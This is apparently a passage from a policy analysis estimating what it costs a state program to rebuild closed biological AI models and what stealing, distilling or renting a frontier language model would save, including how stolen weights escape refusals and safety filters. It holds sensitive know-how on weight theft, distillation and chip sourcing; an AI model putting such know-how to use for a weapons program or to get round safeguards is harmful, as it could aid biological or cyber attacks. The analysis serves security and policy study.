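Epoch AI's dataset covers 361 biological models, 163 of which have compute estimates. Of those 163, 66 are language models for proteins or DNA, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, and 97 are specialized models that predict a particular property, such as AlphaFold. The largest biological language models use about ten times as much computation as the largest specialized models.

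To measure how fast training compute has grown for the largest biological models, Epoch AI kept only those that ranked among the four largest of their type when they came out. That left 18 language models and 17 specialized ones. Compute has grown about 3.7 times a year since 2021 for the language models (interval 2.0 to 6.0) and 2.2 times a year since 2022 for the specialized models (interval 1.1 to 7.4). Both groups had grown faster before then. In the announcement of the expanded dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov describe a rapid rise from 2017 to 2021, followed by a relative slowdown.

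These rates are based on very few models and change with the method. When Epoch AI used the ten largest models instead of the four largest, the rate for language models fell to 2.7 and the rate for specialized models rose to 4.3, with an interval from 0.3 to 22. That interval includes both a steep decline and very rapid growth. The slowdown is also uncertain, because a single steady trend fitted some of Epoch AI's resampled data as well as a trend with a break did.

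The dataset may also miss private models. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to have missed a model far above the trend, since models that use a lot of compute attract attention. This is reasonable for published models but less reassuring for a drug company's private model, which may never appear in a paper and which a state could not just download.

Still, the biological models on record were cheap to train. Most cost less than a scientist's annual salary in chip time, and the largest cost a few million dollars, perhaps ten. Future models may cost much more. Evo 2 cost $4.2 million. If the largest models start from its level of compute and grow 3.7-fold a year for two years, at a constant price per operation, the largest would cost about $58 million. The low end of the interval for the growth rate gives $17 million, and the high end gives $151 million, which is no longer far from the cost of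 a frontier language model. Policies that treat every biological model as cheap to rebuild could therefore be out of date within a few years, though Cheng's results give developers a reason not to keep multiplying their spending on protein data.

Training Evo 2 took a substantial amount of computation, even by the standards of language models. It took about two-thirds as much as DeepSeek V3, a strong Chinese open-weight model released two months earlier, and about a sixteenth as much as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

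### Costs outside the formula

The formula estimates the cost of one successful training run. Brixi and colleagues write that Evo 2 also "required significant investment in machine learning research and engineering". By their account, much of this went into splitting the model across thousands of chips and keeping the parts synchronized, checking that calculations stayed accurate from one version to the next, and writing separate software to run the finished model on several chips at once.

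They also designed a new architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations inside the network. At Evo 2's size, it trains up to 1.3 times as fast as a standard design on sequences of 16,000 letters and up to three times as fast on sequences of a million. A team without this kind of engineering would spend more on chips than the formula suggests. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on the problem during a sabbatical, and few projects can count on such help. But the design and Evo 2's training code are now public.

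The Evo 2 paper has 52 authors and names 22 people as core contributors. If each of the 22 had worked on the model for a year at a cost of $250,000, including overheads, the staff would have cost $5.5 million, more than the estimated $4.2 million for the chips. Both the year and the $250,000 are guesses. A state program might pay its scientists much less, but might also need more of them or take longer.

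Experiments and failed runs add to the cost. At the three language model companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up about 10% to 23% of spending on research computing. If Evo 2's final run were the same share of its total, the project would have used $19 million to $44 million of chip time. That is probably too high, because those companies also do research for future models and train some models that they never release. Still, the Evo 2 team tried different mixtures of training data and found that an obvious way of training on long sequences gave poor results. Anyone who reads the paper can avoid paying to repeat those experiments.

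Data cleaning also takes time. The raw sequences are mostly free, but many are near-copies of each other, and large parts of some genomes are repetitive. The Evo 2 team built a deduplicated collection of 8.8 trillion letters and released it for free. Cheng and colleagues had to combine several public databases and filter out similar sequences before starting their experiments.

A developer must then find out whether the model works. Public tests cover part of this at little cost, but convincing evidence that a model can design well comes from laboratory experiments. Biohub's researchers, for instance, used its new tools to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology, then made and tested them. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target. Computation alone could not have measured these success rates, and a team that rebuilt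 such a model would need its own experiments to know that the copy was as good.

Rental prices may also understate what a state pays if it buys its own chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, though the state could use them for other work afterwards. It could instead buy 256 for under $8 million, but a training run the size of Evo 2's would then take about 11 months rather than six weeks.

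A rough budget for a closed protein model the size of ESM3 might include three full-length training runs, two of which fail, at $2 million each. A team of 15 for a year, at the same assumed $250,000 per person, adds $3.75 million. The total is about $10 million before any laboratory work, or five times the cost of the successful run. On RAND's scale, $10 million is also the maximum budget for a single OC4 operation, the standard kind of state cyberattack.

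## How quickly have other teams rebuilt closed biological models?

Rebuilding a large protein model might cost about $10 million, which a state program can afford, so the time it takes may matter more than the money. The best public evidence on timing comes from AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind described the model in detail but withheld its code and weights. Several teams set out to build their own, and the first free models of similar accuracy appeared within about four months.

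### Six months without the weights

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model on May 8, 2024. The paper has 48 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery.

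One of the main tests was PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures in which a small molecule is attached to a protein. A prediction succeeds if it places the small molecule within an average of 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a meter) of its true position. AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 76% of the time. The best alternative tools reached 52%, according to Quanta Magazine, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a general-purpose model from David Baker's university laboratory, reached 42%.

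At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website and only for non-commercial work. DeepMind wanted to protect its commercial interests, because Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. On November 11, 2024, Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced that the code and weights were available for academic use.

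AlphaFold 3's weights are still available only from Google DeepMind, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (November 2026). The terms permit non-commercial use by universities, nonprofits and government bodies, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). They therefore exclude drug companies more than states. Some people thought DeepMind had withheld the code for fear of biological weapons, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that the company never explicitly gave that reason.

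### The rebuilds

By June 2024, some researchers already wanted to build fully accessible versions of AlphaFold 3 (Callaway, 2024, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*). The Chinese technology company Baidu released the first strong one, HelixFold3, in August. According to *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024), it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters but worse at predicting how proteins bind to each other.

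The startup Chai Discovery released the next one, Chai-1, on September 9. The company's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. That difference is about four structures, too few to show which model is better. The company described Chai-1 as the result of "a few months of intense work". The paper *Chai-1*, by Boitreaud, Dent and colleagues, has only seven named authors, but the company's staff had come from OpenAI, Meta and other AI developers, and most had led AI work at drug companies.

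The best-documented rebuild is Boltz-1, which a team at MIT released in November 2024 after four months of work. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) has 13 authors, three of whom led the project. The team first reproduced the design in the AlphaFold 3 paper's supplement, then tested possible improvements on a smaller network because training the full-sized one repeatedly was beyond their budget. The final model trained on about 8.7 million examples (68,000 steps of 128 each), compared with roughly 38 million for AlphaFold 3, and took about a quarter of the computing time.

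By then Wohlwend and colleagues could run AlphaFold 3 themselves, so they did not have to rely on published scores. They tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the same 541 recent structures, plus 66 from CASP15, a community-wide competition in structure prediction. The three models were about equally accurate. AlphaFold 3 had a slight edge overall, probably because its developers had trained it on additional DNA and RNA data. The differences in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules were within the margin of error.

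Boltz-1 did worse than AlphaFold 3 on a separate check of whether predictions were physically possible, which looks for faults such as overlapping atoms and badly strained bonds. Of Boltz-1's top predictions, 43% passed, compared with 58% of AlphaFold 3's and 27% of Chai-1's. By May 2025, within a year of the AlphaFold 3 paper, the MIT team had added a correction step that raised Boltz-1's pass rate to 97%.

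ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had its own version of AlphaFold 3 by November 2024, according to CBIRT, and published a technical report, *Protenix*, in January 2025. The citation in SBGrid's Protenix entry lists 17 people. *Protenix* describes state-of-the-art results on an updated PoseBusters and several other tests. In February 2026 the company released Protenix-v1. According to The Daily Pac (2026), ByteDance's researchers call it the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a diverse set of tests under the same limits on training data, model size and computation per prediction.

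OpenFold3 took much longer. Its developers, a consortium that had earlier rebuilt AlphaFold 2, released a preview in October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3* explains that the developers needed clarifications and adjustments beyond the published design. Five drug companies had already formed a group to train the model on their own data before the official release, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

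The newest model in this line is ESMFold2, which Biohub released in May 2026. It borrows parts of AlphaFold 3's design but adds a protein language model, ESMC, so it can work from a single sequence. AlphaFold 3 and similar models normally also use an alignment, a set of related sequences lined up for comparison. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports that with alignments, ESMFold2, AlphaFold 3 and Protenix-v1 all scored 0.89 out of 1 for the shapes of single proteins on FoldBench, a newer set of tests. AlphaFold 3 was still slightly ahead for proteins bound to DNA, at 82% against 79% for each of the other two.

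This version of ESMC has only about six billion weights, so one pass through its training data would have cost about $40,000 in chip time, compared with $640,000 at ESM3's size. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, Biohub recruited the team from EvolutionaryScale, the company that built ESM3. These scientists had previously kept their largest model closed, but were now releasing its successors for free.

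| Model | Developer | Released | Delay after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Accuracy against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Under 4 months | Similar on PoseBusters, worse for proteins binding to each other |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months | 77% against 76% on PoseBusters |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | Similar on 541 recent structures |
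| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (report) | 8 months | State of the art on an updated PoseBusters, by its developers' account |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold consortium | October 2025 (preview) | 17 months | Preview version only |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 months | Better on a range of tests, by its developers' account |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | May 2026 | 24 months | Equal for single proteins on FoldBench, slightly behind for proteins with DNA |

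Most of these delays are shorter than the one-year rebuild assumed in the worked example of a biological model. A program could therefore wait for a free model instead of stealing one, at almost no cost. Someone who stole AlphaFold 3's weights the day its paper came out would have been about four months ahead of someone who waited for Chai-1. Researchers already treat the free models as substitutes. For example, *CONFIDE* (2025), a study of errors in structure prediction, used Boltz-1 because of the restrictions on AlphaFold 3, and ran it on four chips.

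### Help from the original

AlphaFold 2 is a less straightforward case because DeepMind released the weights in 2021 but not the training code. The OpenFold consortium rewrote that code and trained a new model that matched the original's accuracy. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes a training run on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

OpenFold's developers considered it too expensive to repeat AlphaFold 2's whole training process. In one stage of that process, an early version of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for proteins whose shapes no one had measured, and the final model then learned from those predictions. OpenFold's developers used DeepMind's finished weights to make the predictions instead. Their model was therefore partly a distillation of AlphaFold 2, and a team trying to match a completely secret model could not take this shortcut.

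Boltz-1 probably benefited from the same shortcut. Wohlwend and colleagues trained it partly on about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, which seem to be the ones generated with DeepMind's weights. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 itself partly on the predictions of an earlier AlphaFold model. If DeepMind had never released AlphaFold 2, the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 would have had to do much more of the work themselves.

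*OpenProteinSet* also reports that a model of this type can reach as much as 90% of its final accuracy in under 3% of the total training time. A program that accepted a less accurate model could save most of the chip time, although its predictions may not be useful without the last few points of accuracy.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have repeatedly built models of this kind. In July 2022, a year after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, nine Baidu researchers released their own implementation, *HelixFold* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2022). They rewrote the model in Baidu's own AI software and roughly halved its training time. Two years later, Baidu was the first to release a strong rebuild of AlphaFold 3.

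ByteDance has produced a second structure predictor. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine contributors, three of them interns. Two others, Chan Lu and Lan Wang, are also on the author list for Protenix, so know-how from the first model probably carried over to the second.

The largest Chinese effort was xTrimoPGLM-100B (xTrimo), built by BioMap and Tsinghua University. It was not a copy of a closed model. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that xTrimo trained on 768 A100s from January 18 to June 30, 2023, and outperformed the largest version of Meta's ESM-2 on most tests. If the chips ran throughout, training took about 3 million GPU-hours. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so the same work would take about 950,000 H100-hours and cost $1.9 million at $2 an hour. Calculating from the model's FLOP instead gives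 $1.1 million.

The training data included more than a billion sequences from public databases. Epoch AI estimated that the main public collections together held about 7 billion protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used. So a Chinese company and a university could obtain both the chips and the protein sequences in 2023. There is no sign that any of these models was built for weapons. But a Chinese state program that wanted a model like AlphaFold 3 could draw on people who have already built several, and would have little reason to steal one.

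### States with fewer chips and specialists

The evidence is much thinner for other states, because the developers of every rebuild in the table are based in the United States or China or rely heavily on people there. No documented case shows how long a similar project would take in a country with few AI researchers and little access to advanced chips.

The MIT team's difficulties show some of the obstacles to rebuilding a closed model. Most academic laboratories in the field have only a handful of GPUs connected at once, so the team needed computing from the US Department of Energy and later from the company Genesis Therapeutics, according to Ouyang in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*. A government could buy or rent enough chips for a model of this size, but expertise is harder to acquire. The Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured structures on which all these models trained,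 has many inconsistencies and special cases. In MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, Wohlwend says there are "no shortcuts" to the knowledge required and describes long nights spent working on the data.

For such a state, OpenFold3's 17 months are probably a better guide than Chai-1's four, and even that may be too short, since the OpenFold consortium had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2. But a program starting today would have more to build on than the MIT team did. Wohlwend and colleagues published their training code, weights and processed data, and ByteDance published its training code and data pipeline. A less skilled team trying to match a future closed model could start from this code.

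This makes a weaker state more dependent on other people's work and its rebuild time harder to predict. It could do well when the closed model is a modest improvement on a free one, but it might be stuck for years if the improvement depends on a new idea.

### Rebuilding without a paper

The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had a lot of help from its developers. Abramson and colleagues published pseudocode for the model's algorithms, diagrams of the network and tables of training settings. But Wohlwend and colleagues found an odd order of operations in one part of the published design, and got better results in small tests when they changed it.

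RoseTTAFold All-Atom gives some idea of how much DeepMind's paper helped later teams. Baker's laboratory is among the best in the world, and it was working on the same problem as DeepMind at the same time, with access to the same public structures. Its model scored 42% on PoseBusters. After DeepMind published its method, Chai Discovery, a startup that named seven authors, reached 77% in four months. The comparison isn't exact, since the two teams had different budgets and only Chai Discovery knew that 76% was possible. But it suggests that the published method saved teams rebuilding the model much more than a few weeks.

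An earlier case points the other way. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2's results at a conference in December 2020 but gave only an outline of how the model worked. Baker's laboratory, a very strong team with little more than that talk to go on, used related ideas to build the original RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. The laboratory published RoseTTAFold about seven months after the talk, in July 2021, at the same time as DeepMind's full paper.

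The developer of a truly secret model would not even give a talk about it. Rebuilders would not know which approach had worked, and they would have no published score to measure their progress against. They might also lack the data if the developer had trained the model on private experiments. A state planning a theft presumably knows that the model exists and has some idea of what it can do, which would also help it rebuild the model. But we should not assume that the state could match the model in four to eight months just because several teams matched AlphaFold 3 in that time.

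Demand also sped up the rebuilding of AlphaFold 3. Its terms excluded commercial use, so anyone who built an equivalent could offer it to the whole drug industry, and MIT News describes a "global race" to do so. Few people would spend months rebuilding a specialized model with little commercial use, so a state program that wanted one might have to do all the work itself.

### Failed attempts

The delays in the table are biased toward teams that succeeded, because teams that give up usually publish nothing. Most of the delays also come from developers reporting on their own models, often using tests they chose themselves.

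A list made before all the results were in partly corrects for the bias of counting only successes. In November 2024, CBIRT named five efforts besides DeepMind's. By January 2025, Baidu, ByteDance and Chai Discovery had produced strong models, while Ligo Biosciences' version had only limited capabilities and OpenFold's was still almost a year from its preview. Three out of five is a good record, but the list left out any team that had not disclosed its attempt.

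Commercial drug-design models are a harder test. In July 2026, Aureka AI's OpenDDE project published a preprint on an attempt to reproduce such proprietary systems with open code and weights. BioAtlas, a registry of biological models, lists as an open question whether outsiders can reproduce them.

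## What would a state save by stealing a frontier language model?

Stealing a frontier language model would save a state program less than the billions its developer spent, because a second builder would not have to repeat all of that spending and the program could get much of the same ability from a free model, an imitation or a paid account. Comparing those billions with the roughly $10 million the program would need to rebuild a biological model therefore overstates the advantage of stealing the language model.

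### The final run and the research behind it

The best-known cost estimates cover only the final training run. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated this cost for 45 models, each among the ten largest of its time. They added the cost of electricity to a share of the hardware's value, based on how many chips each run used and for how long. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (interval 2.0 to 3.1), and if that continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

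Growth since then looks a little slower, at about a doubling each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may lack a more expensive run. It also counts the wear on hardware instead of the price of renting it. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average, so a run that cost $500 million by Poleg's measure might cost $1 billion at rental prices like those used above for Evo 2.

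The research behind a model costs much more than the final training run. Developers run experiments at different scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. In a March 2026 study, Denain and Wu compared the cost of this work with the cost of the final runs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research.

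| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

To estimate the shares for the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu listed the models each had released, estimated the FLOP that went into them, and converted the FLOP to dollars with the formula used earlier for biological models. Companies pay for a model's computing some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months that began one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilization, chip prices and any FLOP counts the companies had not published.

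The MiniMax figure is the least certain. A large part of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video generator that might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the shares at the other two companies. That is a lower bound, because the research spending on Hailuo stays in the total. The study also gives two ranges for how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is trained on scored attempts at tasks. The range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Lower efficiency would make the final runs more expensive, which could raise the shares. The true shares would have to be at least twice the estimates for final runs to make up most of the spending at any of the three companies.

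Anthropic's figures are more recent and much larger. Epoch AI cites reporting by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, but warns that its figures for the company are second-hand and somewhat speculative. The company's stock market filing is a firmer source for 2026. Its computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, with most going to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Computing for research therefore cost more than $4.4 billion in six months, which exceeds the $4.1 billion reported for training in all of 2025. R&D World puts total research and development spending for the same six months at $9.74 billion, which must include much besides chips.

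Spending has risen further since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Both totals include the cost of serving customers.

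A company's spending when it is in a hurry is a poor guide to the cost of a rebuild. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that Anthropic spent about $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A state willing to take longer could avoid that premium.

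### What a follower pays

A thief skips all this research. Based on OpenAI's figures for 2024, a state that had to repeat every experiment itself would spend about $10 for every dollar spent on the final training runs, or $5 billion in total. On this reading, the cost of a single training run greatly understates what theft saves.

But most of that money went on finding out what works, and a follower can learn much of that for free. Denain and Wu list several ways. Ideas spread through papers and rumors. Competitors study a model's behavior to work out how its developer built it, or train on its answers. Just knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to put their effort. A follower that already knew every result would pay only for the final runs, which cost about $500 million for all of OpenAI's releases together. So the same accounts support a replication cost from $500 million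 to $5 billion, depending on how much the follower already knows.

If followers skip experiments, they should use a larger share of their research computing for final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai didn't. Denain and Wu call this evidence inconclusive, and it is arguably even weaker, since most of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears when the video models are left out.

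Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing, about one twenty-third as much as OpenAI. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of hacking and other cyber skills, and it matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. GLM-5.3 itself probably cost more than $216 million, because that figure leaves out chips that Z.ai owns and covers a period that ended more than a year before the ranking.

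Research computing and staff together cost MiniMax $190 million over nine months and Z.ai $255 million over six months, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the companies' accounts. That is roughly $250 million a year for MiniMax and $500 million for Z.ai. Anthropic spent about $7 billion in 2025 on everything except serving customers. The annual figures for the Chinese companies are rough, because one Epoch AI analysis reports almost the same research computing cost for MiniMax over nine months as another reports over twelve.

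A state that wanted its own language model could therefore expect to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and end up some months behind the frontier. That estimate assumes it could hire people as good as Z.ai's, who work in the world's second-largest AI industry. Few governments outside the United States and China could do that. Z.ai also gives GLM-5.3 away, so a weapons program has little reason to spend even that much.

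### Free models and the length of the lead

Theft gives a program an advantage only until open-weight models catch up. A program that stole the best closed model on its release day would have had it for six or seven months before an open-weight model matched it, at least in cyber skills. *Data Insights* does not measure the lag in biology, which could be longer or shorter. Bengio and colleagues' broader estimate, less than a year on prominent tests, is consistent with a lag of six or seven months but is about a year old.

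A weapons program would spend largely the same amount on chips to run a stolen model as a downloaded one, so the main added cost is the theft itself. RAND allows $10 million for a standard state operation. Spread over the six and a half months the program would otherwise wait to download an equivalent model, that is about $1.5 million a month, which a state might well pay for a better model. A top-priority operation at the $1 billion limit would cost about $154 million a month over the same period. To justify that, the program would have to expect an enormous advantage from having the latest model early.

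Few thieves would get a model on the day of its release. If the program gets the weights two months after release, its lead over the free models shrinks to four or five months. An intruder with lasting access could copy each new model as the developer finishes it, so one successful operation would keep the program ahead for as long as the intruder stayed hidden. Copying models before their release would also lengthen the lead.

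Developers replace closed models quickly. Claude Fable 5 came out around June 2026, and by mid-September Epoch AI was ranking its successor, Fable 5.1, which scored 164 on its general index of ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 162. A copy of Fable 5 stolen in June would have been a version behind within about three months. That matters to a company trying to compete with Anthropic, but a weapons program that needs a model for a particular job can keep using a copy that does it after a better model appears. The theft loses its value only when a free model can do the job too.

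AI may shorten the lead by speeding up AI research. Rijo quotes a new warning in Anthropic's filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If that happens at the leading companies first, a stolen copy would fall behind the frontier faster. Open-weight developers might also fall behind, and the copy would then keep its advantage over free models for longer. The thief could also use the stolen model for its own AI research, though this would take far more chips than answering a few scientists' questions.

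The lag also depends on decisions that a state program does not control. Z.ai or Moonshot, another Chinese developer, could stop publishing weights. The program would still have the models it had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the best closed models, and stealing a closed model would become more valuable.

### Imitation

Distillation costs surprisingly little. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Denain and Wu. Suppose that each exchange had 1,000 tokens of question and 2,000 tokens of answer. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, lists prices of $4 per million tokens in and $20 per million out for Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The calculation for Opus 5.5 is:

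13 billion × $4 per million + 26 billion × $20 per million ≈ $570,000

For Fable 5.1, the exchanges would cost $1.4 million. If they were ten times as long, as they might be when a model works as an agent, they would cost between $6 million and $14 million. The imitator must also train a model on the answers. For a free model with a trillion weights, one pass through 39 billion tokens would take about 220,000 GPU-hours by the formula used earlier, or about $440,000 at $2 an hour. Training a mid-sized biological model costs about as much.

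It is harder to say how much ability this transfers. Denain and Wu treat the campaign against Claude as one possible reason why MiniMax could spend a larger share on final runs, but no one can tell from the companies' accounts what the stolen answers were worth. They also mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give it little weight because a model could learn this from AI-written text on the web.

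If a closed model refuses a whole class of biological questions, a weapons program can't use distillation to copy what the model learned about them, because an imitator learns only from the answers it gets. A copy of the weights contains whatever the model learned about the subject, including what its developer trained it not to discuss.

If some open-weight developers keep up partly by distilling closed models, then open-weight models will fall further behind when companies block distillation. This would make the closed models' weights more valuable to a thief. That is hardly a reason to permit distillation, but a company that blocks it should expect more interest in stealing its weights.

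### Paid access

A program could also buy access at trivial cost. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets, using 210 million tokens in 21 hours. If every token were charged at Fable 5.1's output rate, which is higher than its input rate, the tokens would cost $10,500. Anthropic's hourly charge of $0.08 per active agent would add about $1,600. Running a search of this size every day for a year would cost at most $4.4 million.

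So theft saves a customer very little money, and its main benefits are privacy and freedom from refusals. Avoiding refusals could matter a great deal, because a state program would meet them often. In RAND's 2026 test of language-model agents, closed models or separate filters frequently blocked tasks with possible harmful uses, including some ordinary steps in working with viral proteins.

Running a free model on the program's own computers solves both problems. Theft is therefore most useful to a program that needs both secrecy and the newest abilities, and cannot wait for free models to catch up.

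| Alternative to theft | Rough cost | What a stolen copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model as a follower | $250 million to $500 million a year | The money, the years of work, and several months of progress |
| Downloading the best free model | Nothing beyond running it | Six or seven months of progress, if cyber skills are a fair guide |
| Distilling a closed model | $1 million to $15 million, starting from a free model | Abilities that the imitation misses, including in subjects the original refuses to discuss |
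| Paying for a closed model | Up to about $4 million a year for heavy use | Privacy and freedom from refusals |

The first row has by far the largest savings but is the least relevant to a weapons program that would never have built a language model.

### Running a stolen copy

Developers of closed models seldom publish how many weights their models have, so it is hard to say how many chips a stolen copy would need. The largest recent open-weight models offer some guidance. Sacra puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them. Using 64 chips would leave about 2.3 terabytes for the text the model is working on.

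Those 64 chips would also be fast enough for a fairly large group of users. The search by 950 agents used about 2,800 tokens a second. At two operations per weight for each token, and if the model used all its weights every time, that comes to:

2 × 2.8 trillion × 2,800 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Sixteen H100s could supply that at peak speed, or about 53 at 30% utilization. Utilization is often below 30% when chips generate text, and at 10% the program would need about 160. But most models of this size use only a small part of their weights for each token, which reduces the number of chips needed several-fold.

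Renting 64 H100s at the late November price of $2.95 an hour each would cost $1.7 million a year, and buying them at the $30,000 assumed earlier would cost $1.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip. At the same rate per watt, a 100-kilowatt installation, which should be enough for 64 chips, would cost $3.8 million. Even if the stolen model were ten times as large as Kimi K3, the hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars, which a serious state program could afford.

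Export controls would not reliably prevent a purchase of this size. Epoch AI compared trade records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can disagree for other reasons. If the estimate is right, 64 chips would be less than a thousandth of the number smuggled. A state with weaker trading networks than China's might find the chips harder to get.

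A program with a fixed stock of chips might do better with many copies of an efficient free model than with a few copies of a stolen one, at least for work that it can divide into simple pieces. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory that chipmakers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time, or billions based on efficient open models, which is at least ten times as many.

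The thief would also need software to run the weights. A developer writes this software for its own chips, and it is not necessarily stored with the weights. Engineers who already run large open-weight models could probably adapt their own software, which would likely take weeks or months. That is still a noticeable part of a lead that lasts only half a year.

### What the model would do for a program with experts

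Since a state program already has experts, it would gain most from a language model that can take over long stretches of their work.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well agents handle biological models. The RAND researchers tested agents based on seven language models, some closed and some open-weight. The agents could search the web and first had to choose suitable tools for given functions, such as designing a protein. Many scored at or near 80% on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Every model did worse on a second set of questions, where the agents had to work out which tool suited a step in a realistic project. Refusals did not fully explain the drop.

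The researchers then had the agents operate two tools, ESM3 and a program that makes predictions about viruses. The agents had to navigate the tools' code, identify the information they needed and carry out simple operations. They sometimes succeeded, but most could not do so consistently, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or struggling to work without supervision.

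An experienced programmer could notice and correct these mistakes. An unreliable agent may therefore be more useful to a state program than to a novice, who could not tell a good result from a bad one. But the program's biological knowledge would not necessarily improve the agents. When Lee and colleagues added more biological detail to the instructions, performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others. They conclude that even experts may find it hard to predict which information will help.

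The test provides little evidence of what a stolen copy could do. Closed models refused many of the riskier tasks, so the test didn't measure how well they could do them. The operating tasks were also deliberately simple, and models have improved since the study came out in June 2026. Its results probably underestimate what current agents can do with biological tools.

Anthropic's search with 950 agents was a much more ambitious use. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a scientist's. The search helped to identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. Agents can therefore search far more data than a small team could, but someone still has to work out in a laboratory what the results mean.

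Scientists evidently find language models useful. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using one, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold. Some of this use may only have been for help with writing. Software experts' use of agents has grown very quickly. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, for example, recently doubled about every month. If a weapons program's scientists are like these users, they would want agents for programming and data analysis, where the free models are also good.

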